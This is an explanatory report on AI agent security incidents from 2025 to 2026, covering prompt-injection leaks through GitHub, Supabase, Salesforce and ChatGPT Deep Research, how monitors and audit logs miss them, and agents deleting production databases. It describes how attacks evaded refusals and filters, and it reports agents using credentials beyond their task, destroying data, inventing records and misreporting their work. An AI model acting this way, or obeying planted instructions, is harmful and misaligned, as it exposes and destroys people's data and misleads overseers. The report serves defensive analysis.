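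GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anybody can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published about two weeks before EchoLeak, describes a test in which the security firm planted instructions in an issue on a test user's public repository, which contained a simple Pac-Man game. The user also had several private repositories. When the user asked Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted one, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the game. Anyone could read the pull request, which included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

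Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who kept watching would have had to notice that the agent had no reason to open anything private for an issue about a game.

Invariant Labs used its own repositories and reported no success rate, so the test shows that the leak was possible but little about how often it would happen. More importantly, Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't fix the fault alone. The connector's code worked as designed. Like any MCP server, GitHub's server received the tool calls but not the text that prompted them.

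In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking any that contain exposed secrets, such as access tokens, unless the user overrides the block. GitHub (2025) acknowledged in its announcement that this "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The scan would probably have let through everything that Invariant Labs extracted, since a salary and a plan to emigrate are not credentials.

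The other demonstration, in July, targeted the connector for Supabase, a database service, and leaked data through the database itself. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains the scenario, which came from researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, a programming agent, to list the latest support tickets. Customers write those tickets, so an attacker can put instructions in one. Cursor uses an account that is exempt from the rules that limit which rows each user may see. Following the attacker's instructions, it reads a private table of access tokens and adds the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker then reads.

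Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from leaking data by writing it to the ticket. This mode would not have helped a developer whose agent could also send data out through a web browser or an email tool.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied in September that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also objected that the connector didn't bypass the row rules, but conceded that it ran with higher privileges in this case. That distinction would not protect a customer whose tokens had ended up in a stranger's ticket. Supabase acknowledged that its own defences, which included wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimenting with classifiers, reduced the risk without eliminating it.

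It concluded that nobody should connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. Following this advice would have prevented the leak, but it would also have ruled out the developer's request, because a test copy of the database doesn't contain today's support tickets.

### A public form in Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies build agents that use those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, creates web forms for outsiders to fill in and saves their answers in the database as sales leads. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who might fill in such a form.

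Noma Security, a firm that sells protection for AI agents, found that an attacker could send instructions to the agent by putting them in the form's description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives that field a limit of about 42,000 characters, far more than an enquiry needs. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it had a severity score of 9.4 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

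Nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. According to Information Security Buzz, the agent then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, and retrieved customer data. Salesforce, like Microsoft, relied on a list of approved domains to keep data from leaving. Its list failed because one of the domains had expired. Anyone who registered it could have received data at an address Salesforce still trusted.

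By 8 September Salesforce had secured the domain again and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The flaw became public on 25 September. Hackread also relayed advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which was sensible because blocking untrusted addresses does not remove planted text from the database. A year later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported SalesBleed, another set of weaknesses that exposed Agentforce customer data.

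ForcedLeak shows how hard untrusted content can be to find. A lead from a web form sits among the company's own records, so it is harder to recognize as coming from outside than a stranger's email. An agent with no access to the inbox will still read the lead. If a form on Larkfield's website fed its customer database, disconnecting the agent from email wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

### How expert opinion changed

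Researchers disagreed about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia called it the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. He also proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) replied that the pattern wasn't new and didn't need its own term, since models had never been able to take account of where their tokens came from.

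Willison was right about the underlying fault, which Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023. But Ravia had a point about what the victim had to do. Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot had needed a click, which a company could hope careful staff would avoid. EchoLeak needed no click, so careful employees were just as exposed.

Microsoft's severity ratings suggest that it came to take prompt injection more seriously. It dismissed Rehberger's January 2024 report as low severity, then rated EchoLeak critical in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier report covered only one part of an attack. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical, with no confirmed breaches, until EchoLeak established it as practical. This overstates the change, as EchoLeak had no confirmed victims either.

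*ASTELD* argues that once an agent has all three elements of the trifecta, prompt injection stops being a content moderation problem and becomes an authorisation bypass. The concern is then what the agent can reach and do rather than what it writes, so responsibility falls to the people who grant permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that receiving email, retrieving permitted documents and visiting a public web address can each look legitimate. The harm comes from combining them, so a reviewer who approves connectors one at a time could approve every part of an attack like EchoLeak.

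Experts still disagreed about filters. Aim had developed one to detect scope violations as they happen, and Ravia recommended it for agents generally. Willison was deeply suspicious of such products, which often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. He thought the only safe course for people who combine their own tools was to avoid having all three elements at once.

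## July 2025 onward: Agents expose, delete and alter data without an attacker

Willison's test identifies agents through which an attacker could steal data. It doesn't cover an agent that misjudges an ordinary task while holding a credential that can delete a database. Two such deletions, nine months apart, are unusually well documented because the customer and the vendor both published accounts. Press reports are less reliable. For example, Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, the programming agent in the second case, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

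### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of executives and companies. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the database. SaaStr later reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

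Lemkin's app had a single database for both testing and live data. The agent had direct access to it during development, so it didn't have to look for a credential. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only text in the agent's context, and Replit had no way to enforce it.

According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his prompts or the full sequence of events. Without them, outsiders can't reconstruct the deletion step by step. The Stack also thought the word "production" overstated the status of such a new project.

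The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduced. Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the false answer. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the answer if he had known then what he knew now.

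Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Within days, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026 while Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.

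The agent came across a credential that didn't match, looked for another, and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its database. The agent used it to send Railway a single volumeDelete request, which took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live data.

Railway's description of the incident agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A person deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older route through the API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it.

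The two companies disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane says they all have the same unlimited access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing live domains could also delete live data. If that is right, Crane was wrong that all tokens have the same access, but choosing a narrower one would probably not have protected his data.

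Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. Crane's most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

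Railway did have offsite copies, which it keeps in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's post, which many people still quote, predates the recovery.

### Why a confession is not evidence

Both agents produced what the press called a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Cursor's agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this statement as "the agent on the record, in writing".

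When Crane asked for an explanation, the harness sent the model his question and what remained of the earlier conversation. The model wrote a likely answer one token at a time, as it had written the request to delete the volume. If the harness had kept any working notes from before the deletion, the model could use them. Otherwise it had little information beyond the transcript, which Crane could also read. Another model given the same transcript could probably have written a similar confession.

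The rules were also in the context, so the model could list the ones it had broken whether or not they had affected its choice. The way people ask also affects the answer. Lemkin got Replit's agent to rate its mistake on a data catastrophe scale, and it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware, but that score doesn't measure anything.

Replit's agent said that it had destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old. It also said the data was gone for good, which was false. The agent was wrong about facts that Lemkin could look up, so its account of its own motives deserves little trust. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* similarly warned that some details of the second case came from the chatbot.

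Abdelwahab's explanation, that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else, is also an inference, although it fits the sequence of events. The exact context before the request, the tool calls and their results would be better evidence. With these, an engineer could repeat the run many times on a copy, with and without the stray token or a particular rule, and measure how often the agent deletes the volume. Neither company has published such a test.

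### Later reports

Several later reports rest on much less evidence. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a July 2026 Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. The command needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. This reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. The agent stopped and reported the damage without being asked.

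Another developer said on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the claim in September 2026, after the post had disappeared. The claim, including its precise figures, rests on one person's account.

The October report of a lost television season is even weaker evidence about agents. Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished episodes of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, and denied that an agent had acted independently.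 Her account doesn't rule out that a person used an AI tool badly. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again.

Agents can also expose data by accident. In November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed live passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The account relies on the assistant's own admission, which has the same weakness as the other confessions.

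The mechanism is believable, though. Programs often keep passwords in environment variables, and an agent that reads all of these variables puts the passwords into its context. If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness has already sent the passwords there. An undo button can't reverse that, so the owner has to replace every password.

An agent can also send secrets to the wrong person. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026) recounts a story from the chief executive of the software company Zoho, in which a startup's browser agent disclosed confidential details of a proposed merger, including the bidder's name and price, and then sent an email apologising. This too is one person's account.

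### Cyera's 188 cases

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) describe how researchers at the data-security company Cyera gathered 7,246 public reports dated from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and engineers' online discussions. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, then select and group the relevant ones, and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system had caused direct harm with no outside attacker.

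They divided the cases by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Silently corrupted or invented data | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Elsewhere they give the number of exposures as 18. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had reported recovering all of it a month earlier. Some cases hardly involve an agent's choices. In one of their exposures, the records of a Sears customer-service chatbot were in a publicly accessible database, a mistake people were making long before chatbots.

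The collection shows that agents have harmed companies in many ways without an attacker, but it can't show how often. Calculating a rate would require the total number of agent runs, including uneventful ones, which nobody knows. It would also require a reasonably complete count of the harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the current version of the study, acknowledges that dramatic public incidents dominate the collection and that harm which leaves no trace is almost certainly undercounted.

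Nobody knows what share of each type of incident becomes public, so even comparing the rows is risky. If, hypothetically, one deletion in ten became public but only one silent corruption in a hundred, Cyera's 65 deletions would represent 650 and its 23 corruptions would represent 2,300.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies adopting coding agents. Adoption probably explains part of the rise, but reporters and users were also looking for such stories after the Replit incident, so some of it may reflect increased reporting.

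A second study from the same company shows how much the counts depend on definitions. Eisner reports that Cyera randomly sampled 500 cases from the previous three and a half years and found that 219 (44%) fitted what it calls the "Helpful Agent Problem". In the other study, the 344 verified cases were about 5% of the raw records. Eisner's categories include deception that a safety lab observed while testing a model, with no breach of any company's systems. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, which is a reason to look closely at its definitions, though the reliability of each incident report depends on its own sources.

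### Wrong records are harder to notice than missing ones

Users notice a deleted database sooner than an altered record, which still opens and gives them no obvious reason to complain. When PocketOS's database was deleted, rental firms couldn't find their bookings and were complaining by the next morning.

According to a timeline from Evoke Security (2025), Replit's agent was already adding invented people to Lemkin's database by 13 July, before the deletion, while trying to fix faults in the app. Eisner, like many others, describes fake records as an apparent attempt to hide the deletion. If the timeline is right, the agent added at least some of them days earlier because the app needed data to work.

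Halamish and Tokarev's 23 cases of silent corruption include invented records, tests that falsely appeared to pass, and unannounced changes that undid people's work. Their main example is an agent that wrote detailed reports of completing steps that had failed, so a manager who checks only such reports will find nothing wrong.

Suppose Larkfield's agent misreads an old email and changes Hadley Water's discount from 12% to 21%, and nobody notices for four months. Every nightly backup since the change contains the wrong figure, and Larkfield may have deleted the earlier ones. Even if it still has one, restoring the whole database would erase four months of orders. Larkfield needs a history of each record that shows the old value, the new value, the time and the account that made the change. It could then correct the discount alone and look for other changes the agent made that day.

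An attacker can cause the same damage deliberately. The agent in the Supabase demonstration wrote stolen data into a support ticket, but it could have used the same access to change an address or a price.

Agents can also keep a memory, which is text saved from one run and added to the context of later ones. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in that text, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT in 2024. A poisoned memory can affect any later run, even one that deals with a different customer and reads nothing from outside the company, whereas a poisoned customer record affects only the runs that open it. Deleting the document that the planted text came from does not remove the text from memory.

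A mistake can get into memory by the same route. If Larkfield's agent saves a note that Hadley Water gets a 21% discount, it may restore that error after Priya has corrected the database. Anyone repairing the damage has to check the memory as well as the records, which is easier if each saved note includes its date and source. According to Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, previewing an earlier Replit checkpoint brings back the code, the data and the agent's memory from that moment. Somebody still has to work out which checkpoint came before the mistake.

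### Test copies, delays and backups

Most of these deletions would have done little harm if the agent had been working on a copy. Prisma traces most data loss caused by agents to a few commands that change a database's structure. These commands are convenient in development, where the data is disposable, but dangerous on a live system. When older versions of Prisma hit a problem they couldn't handle, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database, and people, and later agents, followed the suggestion.

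Replit now keeps the agent out of live databases altogether, but Replit's *Production Databases* describes one way the agent's changes can still reach them. When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. If the agent deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app deletes it from the live one too. Replit offers a preview in which the user can catch this.

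PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a credential that worked on the live system. A test environment protects live data only if nothing in it, including old scripts and forgotten configuration files, gives access to the live system.

Delayed deletion is a safeguard for when other precautions fail. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its API. A Railway employee confirmed the change to a worried customer, sungkhum, in the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days. A delay is a small burden and works whatever the agent's reason for deleting. But it depends on somebody noticing in time, and 48 hours is short for a system that nobody uses at weekends. It also covers only the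 kind of deletion the vendor had in mind. If an agent empties every table but leaves the volume in place, a delay on deleting volumes never starts.

For those cases a company needs backups that the agent's credentials can't delete. Crane argued, reasonably, that a copy on the same volume shouldn't count as a backup. The need for separate backups predates AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted a large Australian fund's cloud account. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund recovered from a backup with another provider. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, which gave customers who relied entirely on Railway for backups a second reason to keep copies elsewhere.

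Mastiff's broken backup shows why someone has to try restoring a backup before it is needed. Lemkin and Crane both had usable copies but for a time thought they might not, Lemkin because of the agent's answer when he asked and Crane because Railway couldn't tell him.

### Approval, and people who approve by habit

Cyera's first recommended control is to require approval before irreversible actions, which it thinks would prevent most of the deletions it collected. Nobody has tested that estimate. Crane wants a stricter check, a confirmation by text message or email that the agent can't complete itself. He also argues that the service receiving the command must enforce the check, because instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". The failure of Lemkin's eleven warnings supports that argument.

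Requiring confirmation causes problems for automated scripts. Abdelwahab notes that they have long relied on Railway's API carrying out a valid request at once, and nobody is there to answer a text message when a script runs at night. A delay suits these scripts better, since a person has to act only when something has gone wrong.

The greater difficulty is that people stop reading the approval requests. Clicking "yes" every time is little different from choosing "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop. Suppose Priya approves 60 actions a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful one about every 33 working days, and by then she will be used to clicking "yes". Asking her about fewer actions would help more than telling her to concentrate. The agent can read records and save drafts without asking, so that she can focus on deletions, bulk changes and messages to people outside the company.

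She also needs to know what she is approving. The command that wiped the personal website in July 2026 was called "migrate diff", and most people would expect a comparison to be harmless. A useful prompt would have shown that the command was about to empty 22 tables in the live database. Railway's staged changes come closer to this, because they show the user what will change before it happens.

Abdelwahab says Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation for review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo complains that the agent, when asked to look into a connection error, deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement. The complaint does not mention a review step. Either the agent skipped it or the customer approved the change without realising what it would do.

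## August 2025 onward: Data movements that company logs and monitors miss

A leak is harder to notice than a deletion like the one at PocketOS because the company still has its data and nobody's work stops. The only signs may be in the company's logs and monitoring tools. Several faults and two experiments between August 2025 and November 2026 showed how much those logs and tools can miss.

### One request in six records

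Suppose Larkfield gives its sales agent a tool for fetching web pages, so it can read the specification sheets customers link to. A stranger sends an enquiry containing such a link and some planted instructions. Following the instructions, the agent looks up Hadley Water in the customer database and requests a page on the stranger's site, using a web address that contains Hadley Water's 12% discount. It then drafts an ordinary reply.

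Larkfield runs the harness on its own server and pays an AI company to run the model. The agent signs in to the mail system with a service account and reaches the customer database with a key that two other programs also use. With typical settings, six records might show the following:

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Identity log | The service account signed in to the mail system that morning | Whose authority, what it read, what it sent, which text caused it |
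| Customer database's audit log | A search for "Hadley Water" under a shared key, without the records returned | Which agent, whose authority, exactly what it read, what it sent, which text caused it |
| Network monitor | A brief encrypted connection from the server to the stranger's site | All five questions, though it shows where the request went |
| Endpoint monitor | The harness was running and opened that connection | Whose authority, what it read, what it sent, which text caused it |
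| DLP | Nothing, because the request matched none of its rules | All five questions |
| AI provider's log | The prompt and the model's tool call, if the provider kept them | Whose authority, whether the harness carried out the call, which part of the prompt caused it |

The identity log is more useful for detecting a stolen account than a misled agent. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives an example of a sign-in worth investigating, in which somebody passed the extra login check but reached Copilot from a device the company doesn't manage. Larkfield's agent, however, signed in properly from the right server, hours before the leak.

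The network monitor comes closest to detecting the leak, but encryption hides everything in a web address after the site's name, which is where the discount was. The size of the request doesn't reveal the leak either, since a request with the discount is hardly bigger than one without it.

An investigator could try to match the records by time. On a quiet morning, a search at 10:42:07 probably led to a connection at 10:42:09. But if the agent was handling twenty enquiries at once while an invoicing script used the same key, the investigator couldn't tell from the times which search led to which connection. A run identifier would link them, but none of the first five records has one.

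### Why rewording defeats content checks

DLP software can recognise sensitive content by looking for a pattern, such as sixteen digits that pass the arithmetic check for a card number. It can also compare outgoing text with a list of known values, such as customers' account numbers. To fingerprint a document, it divides the text into short, overlapping runs of words, calculates a number from each run and checks whether outgoing text produces the same numbers.

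These methods work fairly well on people, who usually leak a document by attaching it or pasting from it, but a language model writes new text. If a note in Hadley Water's file reads "60 days late in Q2, hold at 12% until cleared", the agent might write that the utility has been slow to pay and gets about an eighth off. That reveals the same facts without repeating any number or phrase from the note. An employee could reword a document too, but a model does it in nearly every answer, without trying to evade anything.

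Some newer products use a language model to interpret what a message means, and these should catch more leaks. They still have to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the information. Hadley Water's discount can appear in a reply to Hadley Water but not in one to its rival, so a check that looks only at the content can't get both cases right.

When someone labels a file or email as confidential, a data loss prevention (DLP) rule can block Copilot from using it. The rule checks the label, so it doesn't have to recognise sensitive wording, but a software error can still stop it from working. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had been summarising confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, although their companies had DLP rules against it. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and said that nobody had seen anything they weren't already permitted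 to see.

The fault was much less serious than EchoLeak because the summaries went to people who could already open the emails. But companies often use such rules to keep certain text out of an AI system altogether, and for those emails the rule had failed without any warning to the customer. A summary is also new text, so unless the product copies the label to it, an employee can paste it into an unlabelled message, where the label no longer protects the content.

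### When Copilot read files without an audit entry

Security staff also look for unusual access, such as repeated failed logins or a sudden bulk download. An agent's access is hard to judge this way because it is permitted. The database records the same search for Hadley Water whether Dana Ortiz asked for a price or text in a stranger's email prompted the search.

Comparing the agent's activity with its past activity doesn't help much. A salesperson might open thirty customer records a day, and three hundred would be suspicious. The agent might open thirty records one day and nine hundred the next because more enquiries came in, or because it chose to check each customer's related accounts. An alarm set for a person would go off constantly, and once Larkfield raises the threshold, the theft of a few records won't trigger the alarm.

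If nobody can spot a leak as it happens, the company depends on the audit log afterwards. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* showed in August 2025 that Microsoft's log could be incomplete. Pistachio makes security training and monitoring software. On 4 July, its researcher Zack Korman was generating audit entries to test a new feature when he noticed that some were missing.

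Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows that Copilot read the file on that employee's behalf. Korman found that if he asked Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary, the log showed no access. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. He doesn't know why, but the result suggests that the log entry depended on what Copilot put in its answer rather than on whether it read the file.

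An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to go through company files without being logged. The accidental gaps may matter more, because they could affect companies where nobody did anything wrong. Hospitals, for example, may rely on the log to show who has seen a patient's records. Korman thinks the log is probably wrong for any company that used Copilot before the fix. He bases this on having come across the gap by chance and gives no rate, so anywhere from a few entries to a large share could be missing.

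Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) traced the gap to files stored in SharePoint Online and reported the fix on 22 August. Microsoft had rated the fault "important" but issued no CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers because they didn't need to install anything. Even with nothing to install, customers might have needed to know that records from before August were unreliable, especially if they had used them in an investigation or a lawsuit.

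Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year before Korman, according to Pistachio. If so, Microsoft knew of the gap for about a year while customers relied on the log.

### The instruction is usually missing

In a complete Copilot audit record, Microsoft lists the user, the time, the application, the agent's name and version, the model, and each file or message that Copilot read, created or changed, with its sensitivity label. These details largely answer the first three questions. However, the record identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's reply only by number and has no field for the text of either.

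One field does bear on the cause, because it shows whether Microsoft's classifier detected a prompt injection in a particular file or email. But the EchoLeak email was written to get past that classifier, so a record of the attack would presumably have shown no detection. An investigator would have to open every item on the list and look for planted instructions, which would work only if the list was complete and the attacker's email was still there.

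There are good reasons to leave the text out of the audit log. Splunk points out that showing it to every administrator who can read the log would seriously invade employees' privacy. It would also give anyone who took over an administrator's account a large collection of company secrets. An ordinary audit log can avoid these risks because "user opened file" fully describes the event, but a record of what an agent did is incomplete without the text.

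Agents that companies build themselves often keep no better record. The log includes the database search that a planted instruction caused, but the instruction itself is lost when the run ends unless a programmer has chosen to save the prompt.

### ShadowLeak

Larkfield could put monitors on the server that runs its harness, but Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2025, runs on OpenAI's servers. It spends up to half an hour reading web pages, and the user's mailbox if one is connected, and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes how one email could make the agent send out personal details from a user's Gmail account.

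The security firm's email looked like an ordinary work message and could hide its instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were to find an employee's name and address in another message and open a web address with those details attached. When the user asked for research into that day's emails, the agent read both messages and opened the address. The user didn't have to open the email, and nothing on the screen showed the leak.

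EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to load an image, so the data left from the victim's computer. In ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool made the request from inside OpenAI's systems. A company's web gateway or laptop monitor could not have intercepted the request because it never passed through either. The company would have seen only an employee's normal encrypted connection to ChatGPT. Restrictions on which images ChatGPT could display didn't apply, and Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

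The agent refused early versions of the attack, and when Radware gave it a suspicious address, it sometimes searched for the address online instead of opening it. Radware succeeded by getting the model to disguise the personal details before a later check saw the request, which is another case of the rewording problem. Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

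Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. A customer would have needed OpenAI's records to find out whether anyone had used the attack before August. Gmail's log could at most have recorded that ChatGPT read some messages, as the user had asked.

Radware, which sells a product for protecting agents, recommends monitoring an agent's actions to check that they still serve the user's purpose. Only OpenAI can directly see the actions of an agent like Deep Research, so a customer can monitor them only if OpenAI shares them.

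### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at eBay that tested whether a company could catch leaks by checking an agent's answers. The researchers built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put a secret in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The harness fetched the page automatically and added its title, description and text to the prompt.

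The researchers hid instructions in one of four parts of the page, telling the agent to send out the secret. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions told it to send the secret in one request or in a less recognisable form. They ran each of the sixteen combinations thirty times and counted the requests that arrived at a server they controlled.

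Requests reached that server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those, the agent's summary looked harmless, so someone reading only the summaries would have missed about 400 leaks. In 120 other runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server, so such requests were not part of its normal behavior.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about the agents companies use now. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by leaving the secret in plain view and giving the agent hardly any instructions beyond how to use its tools. They suggest that more capable models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Ye and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for simple attacks like these, since most of the models they tested almost never obeyed a plain upload order hidden in a web page.

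The 95% figure may generalize better, though it also comes from a single model. An agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs, and the usual design doesn't require the answer to mention every request. Checking only the answers can therefore miss requests that appear in the tool calls.

Lan and colleagues then tried some defences, with thirty runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the page as untrusted data made no difference. Doing both lowered the rate to 57%.

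They also tried two simple DLP filters, one for words such as "password" and one for the random-looking strings typical of keys. No data left with either filter on, but attempts to send it also fell, from all thirty runs to seven with the first filter and none with the second. This is odd because a filter that inspects a request after the model has made it shouldn't affect how often the model tries. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking strings while the second filter was active, but doesn't explain how it could have known about the filter. Until somebody repeats the test, these results are weak evidence for DLP.

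The filters were also tested against only the simplest kind of leak. An attacker can make each request look harmless on its own, so a tool that inspects requests one at a time can miss the leak even if it applies every rule correctly. This less recognisable form is also less reliable, reaching the researchers' server in 77% of runs, compared with 99% for the plain form.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

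An agent sends its whole context to the company that runs the model, even if it never leaks data through a tool. Larkfield has no monitors at that company, and Larkfield's log would show a successful call no matter what happened to the text afterward.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos, where Moore leads research, tested this with canary tokens, which are bait that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so any use of the bait identified the prompt it came from.

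The bait exposed breaches at three companies that run models for others. One breach had begun by mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with the roughly two hundred AWS keys in those requests. They tried some of the keys within hours and used them to look for more credentials. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, because the same systems handled both.

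Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. A reseller who turns on request logging can read and keep everything. The resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to Dragos's test servers with what they had found in the requests.

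Many AI services offer a setting called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't routinely store requests after processing them. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had this setting on. An attacker inside the provider's systems can still copy a prompt while the model is processing it.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it didn't name, had visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts that asked for no data collection or zero retention. In response to related findings from OpenRouter, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties, and it turned off the mechanism on the routes where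 it had confirmed the problem.

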